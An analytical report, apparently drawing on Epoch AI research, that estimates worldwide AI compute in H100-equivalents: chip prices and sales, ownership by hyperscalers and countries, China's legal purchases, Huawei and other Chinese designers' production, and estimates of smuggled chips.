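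The analysts then estimate the price from the cost of making a TPU. They add up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and smaller items such as power delivery. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so they divide the total by one minus Broadcom's gross margin. A TPUv7 costs between $4,600 and $5,500 to make. At a cost of $5,000, a 60% margin gives a price of $12,500, and a 50% margin gives $10,000. Their median price estimate is $12,000, but other firms' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

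The mix of TPU models is just as uncertain, and Google reveals little about it. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly to have newer models replace older ones sooner. Its estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

The best evidence for the number of Trainium2s, Amazon's main AI chip, is Amazon's announcement in February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million of them, or about 0.9 million H100e. Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million by looking at two large Amazon data centres and guessing what share of all Trainium2s they held. That estimate was 80% too high, which shows that extrapolating from a few visible sites can produce large errors even when the sites themselves are well understood.

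AMD falls between Nvidia and Google because it sells AI chips openly but reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors. The main separate figure for AI chips is AMD's statement that they brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that the sellers had together sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it during that year. Nvidia accounted for over 13 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The total leaves out chips from smaller designers such as Intel and Cerebras and those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

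Such a total goes out of date quickly. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4.5 million H100e, based on the Nvidia figure and market share in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Epoch AI found in autumn 2026 that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sellers would have added 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to roughly 42 million by the end of September.

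That extrapolation could be somewhat high. *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 117%, or a factor of 2.2, over the year to its August 2026 results. However, computing power can grow faster than revenue when newer chips do more operations per dollar. Google's supply has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power was equivalent to 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

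### From customers to countries

To divide a world total into national totals, an analyst needs to know who bought the chips, and the billing address is a poor guide. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest full financial year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Many of these customers are server manufacturers, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

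Epoch AI therefore tries to identify the final owners, starting with the hyperscalers. Nvidia has disclosed that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue for most of 2025. That group apparently includes Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta, which has no cloud business, so the combined share of all five hyperscalers must be higher. Financial analysts have estimated individual companies' shares of Nvidia's revenue. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft's at 19% of total revenue through January 2025, or 21% to 22% of data-centre revenue.

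Few analysts have published newer shares, so Epoch's researchers adjusted the old ones to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending. For example, if Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so they raised the share to about 13%. Their other central estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

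Large buyers also get discounts, so their share of the chips is bigger than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, their number of chips has to go up by this factor:

**(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

By this method, the five companies, all American, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone held around 5 million H100e, mostly TPUs. Adding Elon Musk's xAI, with about 550,000 H100e, and the neocloud CoreWeave brings the American-owned share to nearly 80%, and including smaller American owners would raise it further.

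These figures are for owned compute. American hyperscalers commonly build data centres abroad, and Epoch AI doesn't try to locate their chips in its ownership estimates. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 was in the United States.

For most other countries, the closest thing to a sales figure is Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", its term for projects to build up a country's own AI capacity. This was 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia sold roughly 8 million H100e that year, so sovereign customers would have bought about 1.2 million if they chose the usual mix of chips. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations of these customers but gives no figure for each. "Sovereign AI" is also a marketing term with no clear definition. Companies, including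 some neoclouds, own many of the projects that governments promote, so adding neocloud sales to sovereign sales could count the same chips twice.

### What China has bought legally

China is easier to track because Nvidia and AMD designed chips specifically for the Chinese market to comply with export rules, and Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought nearly all of them. The table combines Epoch AI's revenue shares, prices and totals.

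| Chip | Main period of sale | Basis | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | February to October 2022 | 10–20% of A100 sales | 70,000–140,000 | 20,000–45,000 |
| A800 and H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | About 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue | Over 150,000 | About 150,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | About 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue | About 1.46 million | About 220,000 |
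| AMD MI308X | 2025 | $390 million of sales | About 32,500 | Under 10,000 |

The H20 figure is the most certain. The worked example above gave 1.06 million chips for the year to January 2025. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth in the following quarter, which at $11,400 each adds about 400,000. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report in which analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million, close to the 1.06 million calculated above. Nvidia sold about $500 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, but that is around 3% of the total.

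The A100 row covers only 2022, although Nvidia had been selling the chip since 2020, and is based on the assumption that Nvidia's revenue was about the same in each quarter of that year. The figure for the A800 and H800 comes mostly from subtraction. Epoch AI's median estimate for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, and subtracting the H20s and the middle of the A100 range leaves about 150,000. The number of chips must be higher, because an A800 counts as only about a third of an H100e, but Nvidia has not published separate figures for the two models. The number of MI308X chips is the revenue divided by a price of $12,000. AMD designed the MI308X to stay under the American performance limit of 4,800 TPP, so each chip counts as at most 0.3 H100e.

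China had legally bought a little over 400,000 H100e of American chips by the end of 2025, about 2% of the world total. Including Huawei's chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

The H200 could change these numbers a lot, because each one counts as nearly seven H20s. An exporter seeking a licence under the American case-by-case policy also has to show that the sales won't reduce supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components*. Nvidia had received licences but shipped no H200s by the end of January 2026.

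Since then, the Chinese government has been the bigger obstacle. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to mainland China. The Chinese government had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, so the number that had reached users by late November was probably in the tens of thousands.

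The stockpile in Hong Kong is larger than all the American AI compute that China had legally bought since 2022. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a distributor, so its China sales could include the stockpiled chips even though no Chinese laboratory can use them yet. An estimate of accessible compute should leave these chips out until they cross the border.

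### Chips that are sold but not running

Hong Kong is an extreme case of a general problem with sales figures, which contain little information about what happens to a chip after delivery. The first buyer is often a server manufacturer. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts operating between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with one quarter as the central estimate.

When sales are growing this fast, even a short delay leaves many chips idle. With a one-quarter delay, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, a half-quarter delay would raise the figure to about 18 million, and a two-quarter delay would lower it to about 12 million. This range is wider than most of the pricing errors would produce, and a shortage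 of power or buildings could lengthen the delay further.

Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold don't appear in the total. The company's inventory was valued at $21 billion at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to about 30% of a quarter's sales. The comparison probably understates how many chips were on the way, because accountants generally value inventory at cost. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so finished chips would sell for around four times their value in the accounts. But some of the inventory must be parts and half-finished products, so multiplying the whole $21 billion by four would give too high a figure.

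Old chips cause the opposite error, because Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired. Its analysts think an AI chip typically lasts between three and six years, so some of those sold in 2022 are probably no longer in use. This has little effect on the world total so far. From February 2022 to January 2024, Nvidia earned about $50 billion in compute revenue by selling roughly 1.5 million H100e. Even if all of those chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, the world total would fall by less than 8%.

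The possible error is much larger for China. The A100s, A800s and H800s that it bought legally in 2022 and 2023 make up about 45% of its official Nvidia compute, because the H20s that followed were so slow. The legal part of China's total therefore depends heavily on how long Chinese operators keep these older chips running. They have good reason to do so, because for most of the time since October 2023 they could not legally buy anything as fast as an H800.

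## Estimating chips made at home

Dividing revenue by price works poorly for Huawei, China's largest AI chip company, because it isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish its chip sales. Analysts instead estimate how many chips its suppliers could have made.

A chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints the same circuit many times. Each copy is a die. Some dies have defects, and the yield is the share that work. In packaging, a company joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make a finished chip, and some packages fail too. The dies that do the calculations are called logic dies, so the sum has a logic ceiling and a memory ceiling:

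**logic ceiling = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per finished chip**

**memory ceiling = memory stacks per year ÷ stacks per finished chip**

**finished chips per year = the lower ceiling × packaging yield**

### How many dies SMIC can make

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each and eight memory stacks. Advanced factories use wafers 300 mm across, which have enough area for 106 of these dies, but the ones that overlap the round edge are useless. A standard approximation allows for them, with *d* as the wafer's diameter and *A* as the die's area:

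**dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

For the 910C this gives 106 − 26 = 80.

Yield is harder to pin down. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures other companies' designs), doesn't publish it. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, and if defects fall evenly across the wafer, yield drops exponentially as the area grows. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work. That means about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and the same defect rate gives these results for larger dies:

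| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, also has two dies. A wafer would therefore supply about 25 of them, compared with only seven 910Cs. Each 950 is slower, at about 0.5 H100e against 0.77, but a wafer of 950s still provides more than twice as much computing power. Epoch AI thinks that is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies.

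The number of wafers comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025), whose baseline scenario allots at most 20,000 a month to Ascend chips. It says this would produce millions of dies per month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million 910C dies, including defective ones, so the figure is probably per year. At 18% yield, the logic ceiling is 20,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.18 ÷ 2, or about 1.7 million 910Cs a year. At 40% yield, it is 3.8 million.

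Analysts also disagree about SMIC's total capacity for chips of this class, known as 7-nanometre. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February Nikkei report that all of China was making fewer than 20,000, presumably also per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. If Nikkei was right and only 5,000 of those wafers went to Ascends, China could make at most about 430,000 of the chips at 18% yield.

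SMIC's published capacity doesn't show how many AI chips it can make, because the figure covers every kind of chip. AnySilicon puts it at 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. That equals about 490,000 wafers of 300 mm, most of them for older types of chip.

Production also takes a long time. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to packaging, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. Ascends finished in 2026 therefore began as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. Multiplying SMIC's monthly capacity at the end of 2026 by twelve would give a number closer to output in 2027 than in 2026.

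### How much memory there is

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 910Cs, far below the limit set by logic production. With the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, output would be 200,000. Doubling SMIC's yield wouldn't change this result, so the recent debate has been mostly about memory.

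Patel and colleagues' own estimate was 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Making 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks even if no package failed, so they may have rounded the number of stacks down.

The figure of 2 million stacks includes only CXMT's expected production. Patel and colleagues thought China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, so they added nothing for leftover stock. Any foreign memory still in storage would raise the ceiling. At an 80% packaging yield, each extra million stacks would add 100,000 working 910Cs.

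Recent evidence suggests that CXMT may not reach even 2 million stacks in 2026. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report from late October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, was usable, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

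CXMT's output could still rise quickly, because a small improvement in the success rate of each layer greatly increases the share of memory stacks that work. Suppose the Reuters figures refer to complete eight-layer stacks, and one bad layer ruins a stack. If each layer succeeds 85% of the time, 27% of stacks work (0.85⁸). At 90% per layer, 43% of stacks work, and at 96%, 72% do.

### Dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea

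Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China can make, because many of the parts were foreign. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through a proxy company, Sophgo.

That was enough for all the Ascend chips Huawei made in the next two years. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's production at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and building them took about 2.5 million after allowing for packages that failed. SMIC also made Ascend dies in those years, and Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough for 1 million 910Cs in 2025. But SMIC's output can't be confirmed from the number of finished chips,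 since Huawei could have built them all without SMIC's dies.

The memory was foreign too. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that gap, by Patel and colleagues' count, and 11.4 million in all. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. Epoch AI estimates how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

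1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It then made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. At an 80% packaging yield, making them took 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

The estimate depends heavily on the first assumption. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 working chips.

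Smuggling has continued since the controls took effect. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a method that The Information uncovered. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether they ban a packaged chip depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for data centres. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where technicians melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp along the way, so even an accurate count of smuggled stacks would exceed the number Huawei could use.

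Epoch AI estimated the volume from the monthly revenue published by two distributors of Samsung memory. It treated revenue above the normal level as coming from smuggling and converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, and the assumed price is an obvious weakness. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Middlemen take some of that, but if the distributors raised their prices too, the same revenue would represent much less memory.

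Chips made with foreign parts belong in an estimate of China's stock, since they run in Chinese data centres, but not in an estimate of what China could make without foreign suppliers.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. It matched each source of memory to a chip that could use it. The 950PR uses memory that is probably similar to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950DT needs modern HBM. The last column below multiplies Epoch AI's counts by 0.505 H100e for each type of 950 and 0.77 for the 910C.

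| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, plus savings from HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

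Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e. It expected Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips totaling 23 million H100e, so Huawei would make 3.8% as much AI compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. Huawei's chip count nearly doubles from 2025, but its computing power rises only by about two-thirds because the 950s do fewer 8-bit operations than the 910C.

The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumed a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. Treating 30,000 as a year-end figure and adding the lag cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

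Even that now looks too high, given reports that CXMT was only about to start limited production of HBM3E in late October and that no Chinese firm had volume production in November. CXMT could have supplied some older HBM3 in the meantime, and Downing notes that Huawei ships its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM were made, Huawei's output would fall to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100e, which is 3.3% of Nvidia's.

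The most important row in the table is the 950PR, and its figure of 750,000 is a reported Huawei plan. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is somewhat reassuring, but both numbers depend on Huawei's own plans.

Other reports are hard to reconcile with 1.5 million. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips, unless Huawei had many older dies in stock or Bloomberg's sources used "die" to mean a finished chip.

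Huawei's expected revenue also suggests a lower number. Tom's Hardware says Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 of those would bring in $6.4 billion and leave less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites sources who were quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card by September. Huawei may not count chips that it installs in its own cloud as sales, which would explain part of the low revenue per chip, but 1.5 million is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

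### The other Chinese designers

Huawei's competitors are easier to count, because several publish annual reports or have issued share prospectuses. ChinaTalk compiled these totals in April 2026:

| Designer | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
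| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

Together they sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as the 1.25 million Ascends in ChinaTalk's count, but those chips amount to only 204,000 H100e. Adding Huawei's 701,000 gives 904,000 H100e for all Chinese designers, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The figures for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame are for roughly mid-2025, so the dates don't quite match. ChinaTalk left out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish no usable specifications.

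Cambricon shows how much a company report can improve on a forecast. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, but some were small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removed them as follows:

1. Cambricon's unit sales grew by 201.57% in 2025, so it sold 38,943 chips in 2024.
2. About 25,042 of those were Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip, which leaves 13,901 small ones.
3. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each.
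4. They brought in 3.39 million yuan in 2025, which at the same price means about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

The second step is the weakest. Cambricon produced 25,042 chips in total in 2024, and Epoch AI uses that as the number of 590s sold because independent estimates were 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance's reported purchase of about 20,000 chips also supports this number. That is 80% of 25,042, and Cambricon's largest customer, which many observers believe is ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue in 2024. An error here would have little effect on the 2025 estimate. Even if Cambricon sold twice as many small chips as Epoch AI thinks, the number of 590s would fall by less than 7%.

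Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* reported an earlier forecast of 142,000 chips for 2025, almost 30% above Epoch AI's result. Adding the 25,000 chips from 2024 gives 167,000, close to ChinaTalk's 170,000, while Epoch AI's figures for the two years add up to only 135,000. ChinaTalk may therefore have counted chips that Cambricon never sold.

Cambricon's plans for 2026 are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warns that low yields at SMIC and scarce HBM could limit its production. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) points to competition for SMIC's capacity. All these designers rely on the same few suppliers, so an analyst can't add up their targets as if they were independent.

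### Whether analysts underestimate Chinese output

Estimates of Huawei's production of Ascend chips in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and Patel and colleagues 805,000. Patel and colleagues considered 200,000 far too low. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips with no foreign parts, in which case both figures could be roughly right.

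There are also reasons to expect faster growth. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough memory, China could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They thought it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks by switching less than half of its ordinary memory wafer capacity to HBM. SMIC could free up capacity by making fewer phone chips, and Huawei is building factories that could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has reportedly begun making 7-nanometre chips, although heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

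The 950PR is the best evidence for underestimation. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei must already have been developing the 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026. It uses slower memory because its main job is reading prompts, a task limited mainly by arithmetic speed. If Huawei meets its plan, half of its 2026 production won't be limited by HBM supply. The production formula can underestimate output because it assumes a fixed design, which chipmakers can change when a part runs short.

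The main reply is that even very high production would leave China far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still be about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's in those years, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and its production is also growing. The think tank described 800,000 chips for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but 800,000 is now Epoch AI's central estimate. The pessimists about Huawei therefore underestimated how many chips it would make, but their conclusion that it is far behind Nvidia still holds.

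That reply is much less helpful for measuring China's own compute. Another million Ascend 950s would raise Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's by only about two percentage points. But they would add about 500,000 H100e to China's stock, more than the combined computing power of all the American AI chips it legally bought from 2022 to the end of 2025.

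## Estimating smuggled and diverted chips

Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to a country other than China. The world total already includes them, so estimates of smuggling affect only how much of that total is assigned to China rather than to other countries. Analysts start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, then estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected.

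Nvidia used to say that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", a claim that Tom's Hardware quoted and disputed. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) summarises his defence as a claim that Nvidia didn't know. Huang's admission settles whether smuggling happens, but its scale still has to be estimated from outside evidence.

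### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It covers chips that physically entered China, so it excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. It estimates the total in two ways, first from diversion, the point at which chips leave the legitimate supply chain, and then from resale inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

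For the diversion route, they listed the allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that were known to have failed. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power:

| Case | Alleged chips | Alleged H100e | Share assumed to have reached China | H100e at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50–100% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 0–100% | 56,000 |
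| Ten smaller cases | 29,000 | 28,000 | taken here as 100% | 28,000 |
| All | 159,000 | 280,000 | | 190,000 |

Epoch AI gives the totals as 157,000 chips and 282,000 H100e, which differ slightly because of rounding.

The US Department of Justice accused several employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors described only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025, but they alleged that the front company couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that most of those it ordered went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. Counting only the $510 million would lower the estimate for this case to about 29,000 H100e.

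The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown that the remaining 50,000 or so are in China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't checked, so the assumed range starts at zero.

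As of April 2026, most of the allegations on the list were still unproven in court. One of the firmer entries, the Hao Global case, is supported by a plea deal but involves only 1,776 H100s. The analysts also reduced the list's total to account for false or exaggerated reports, using a central estimate that 80% of it was accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. This lowers the 190,000 H100e in the table to about 152,000.

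### What share of smuggling comes to light

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that has surfaced in public:

**smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate**

The answer depends more on the detection rate than on anything else:

| Detection rate | Allegations at face value (H100e) | After both discounts (H100e) |
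|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for this route, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Both ends of the interval are close to those in the table. The median is lower than 610,000, probably because the simulated ranges aren't centred on the midpoints used here.

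Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips, so the analysts based their median estimate of 25% on studies of other offences. Those studies found that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud was detected. The analysts think chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also discover that person's earlier shipments, even if nobody intercepted them.

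The rate may be lower. BIS had just six export-control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Other cases from 2025 may also still be secret, since officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

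Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. With 60% as the upper limit, the lowest figure in the table would rise from 190,000 to about 250,000, and the median would barely change.

Using a single rate for every case is also crude, since a scheme worth billions of dollars is presumably harder to hide than one worth a few million. If 60% of the compute in large schemes had surfaced but only 10% of the compute in small ones, the two large cases would imply about 215,000 H100e and the ten small ones about 227,000. The total would be 442,000 H100e instead of 610,000.

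Fixing the detection rate in advance also makes the estimate rise too much when prosecutors expose an old scheme. At 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each additional H100e in the allegations adds 3.2 H100e to the estimate. But the new case also shows that detection was better than it had seemed, so an analyst who adds it should raise the detection rate too, which would offset part of the increase.

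### Counting the sellers in China

One way to estimate the number of smuggled and diverted chips is to multiply the number of resellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so many sellers advertise openly. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11.

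Grunewald and Fist devised this calculation for 2024. They assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling an average of between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips a year each:

**75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips**

Epoch AI kept these ranges for 2024 but widened the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 for 2025, because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one company. Finally, to account for buyers who arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumed that sellers handle 82% of the chips, so the 118,000 above would become 118,000 ÷ 0.82, or 144,000.

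The weakest input is sales per seller. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, which is roughly the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips, an eighth of the figure above. The range extends much higher because a few reported orders were for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. This is reasonable, since a handful of big dealers could easily outsell all the others combined, but it means that most of the estimated volume comes from dealers nobody has counted.

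Epoch AI modeled sellers' volumes by combining one factor that moves the whole market with separate variation for each seller. Letting each seller's volume vary only independently would make the total look more certain than it is, while giving all sellers the same uncertain average would make the range extremely wide.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among the listings that stated a quantity, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400, which implied that sellers had around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, and a seller can list chips before obtaining them. The 100,000 also counts chips in stock, not a year's sales, so its similarity to their annual figure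 is only weak evidence for that figure.

For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Averaging the two routes

Epoch AI drew a simulated value for each route and averaged them, many times over, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The median was 660,000 H100e, more than all the American AI chips that China legally bought over the same period, and the 90% interval was 290,000 to 1.6 million.

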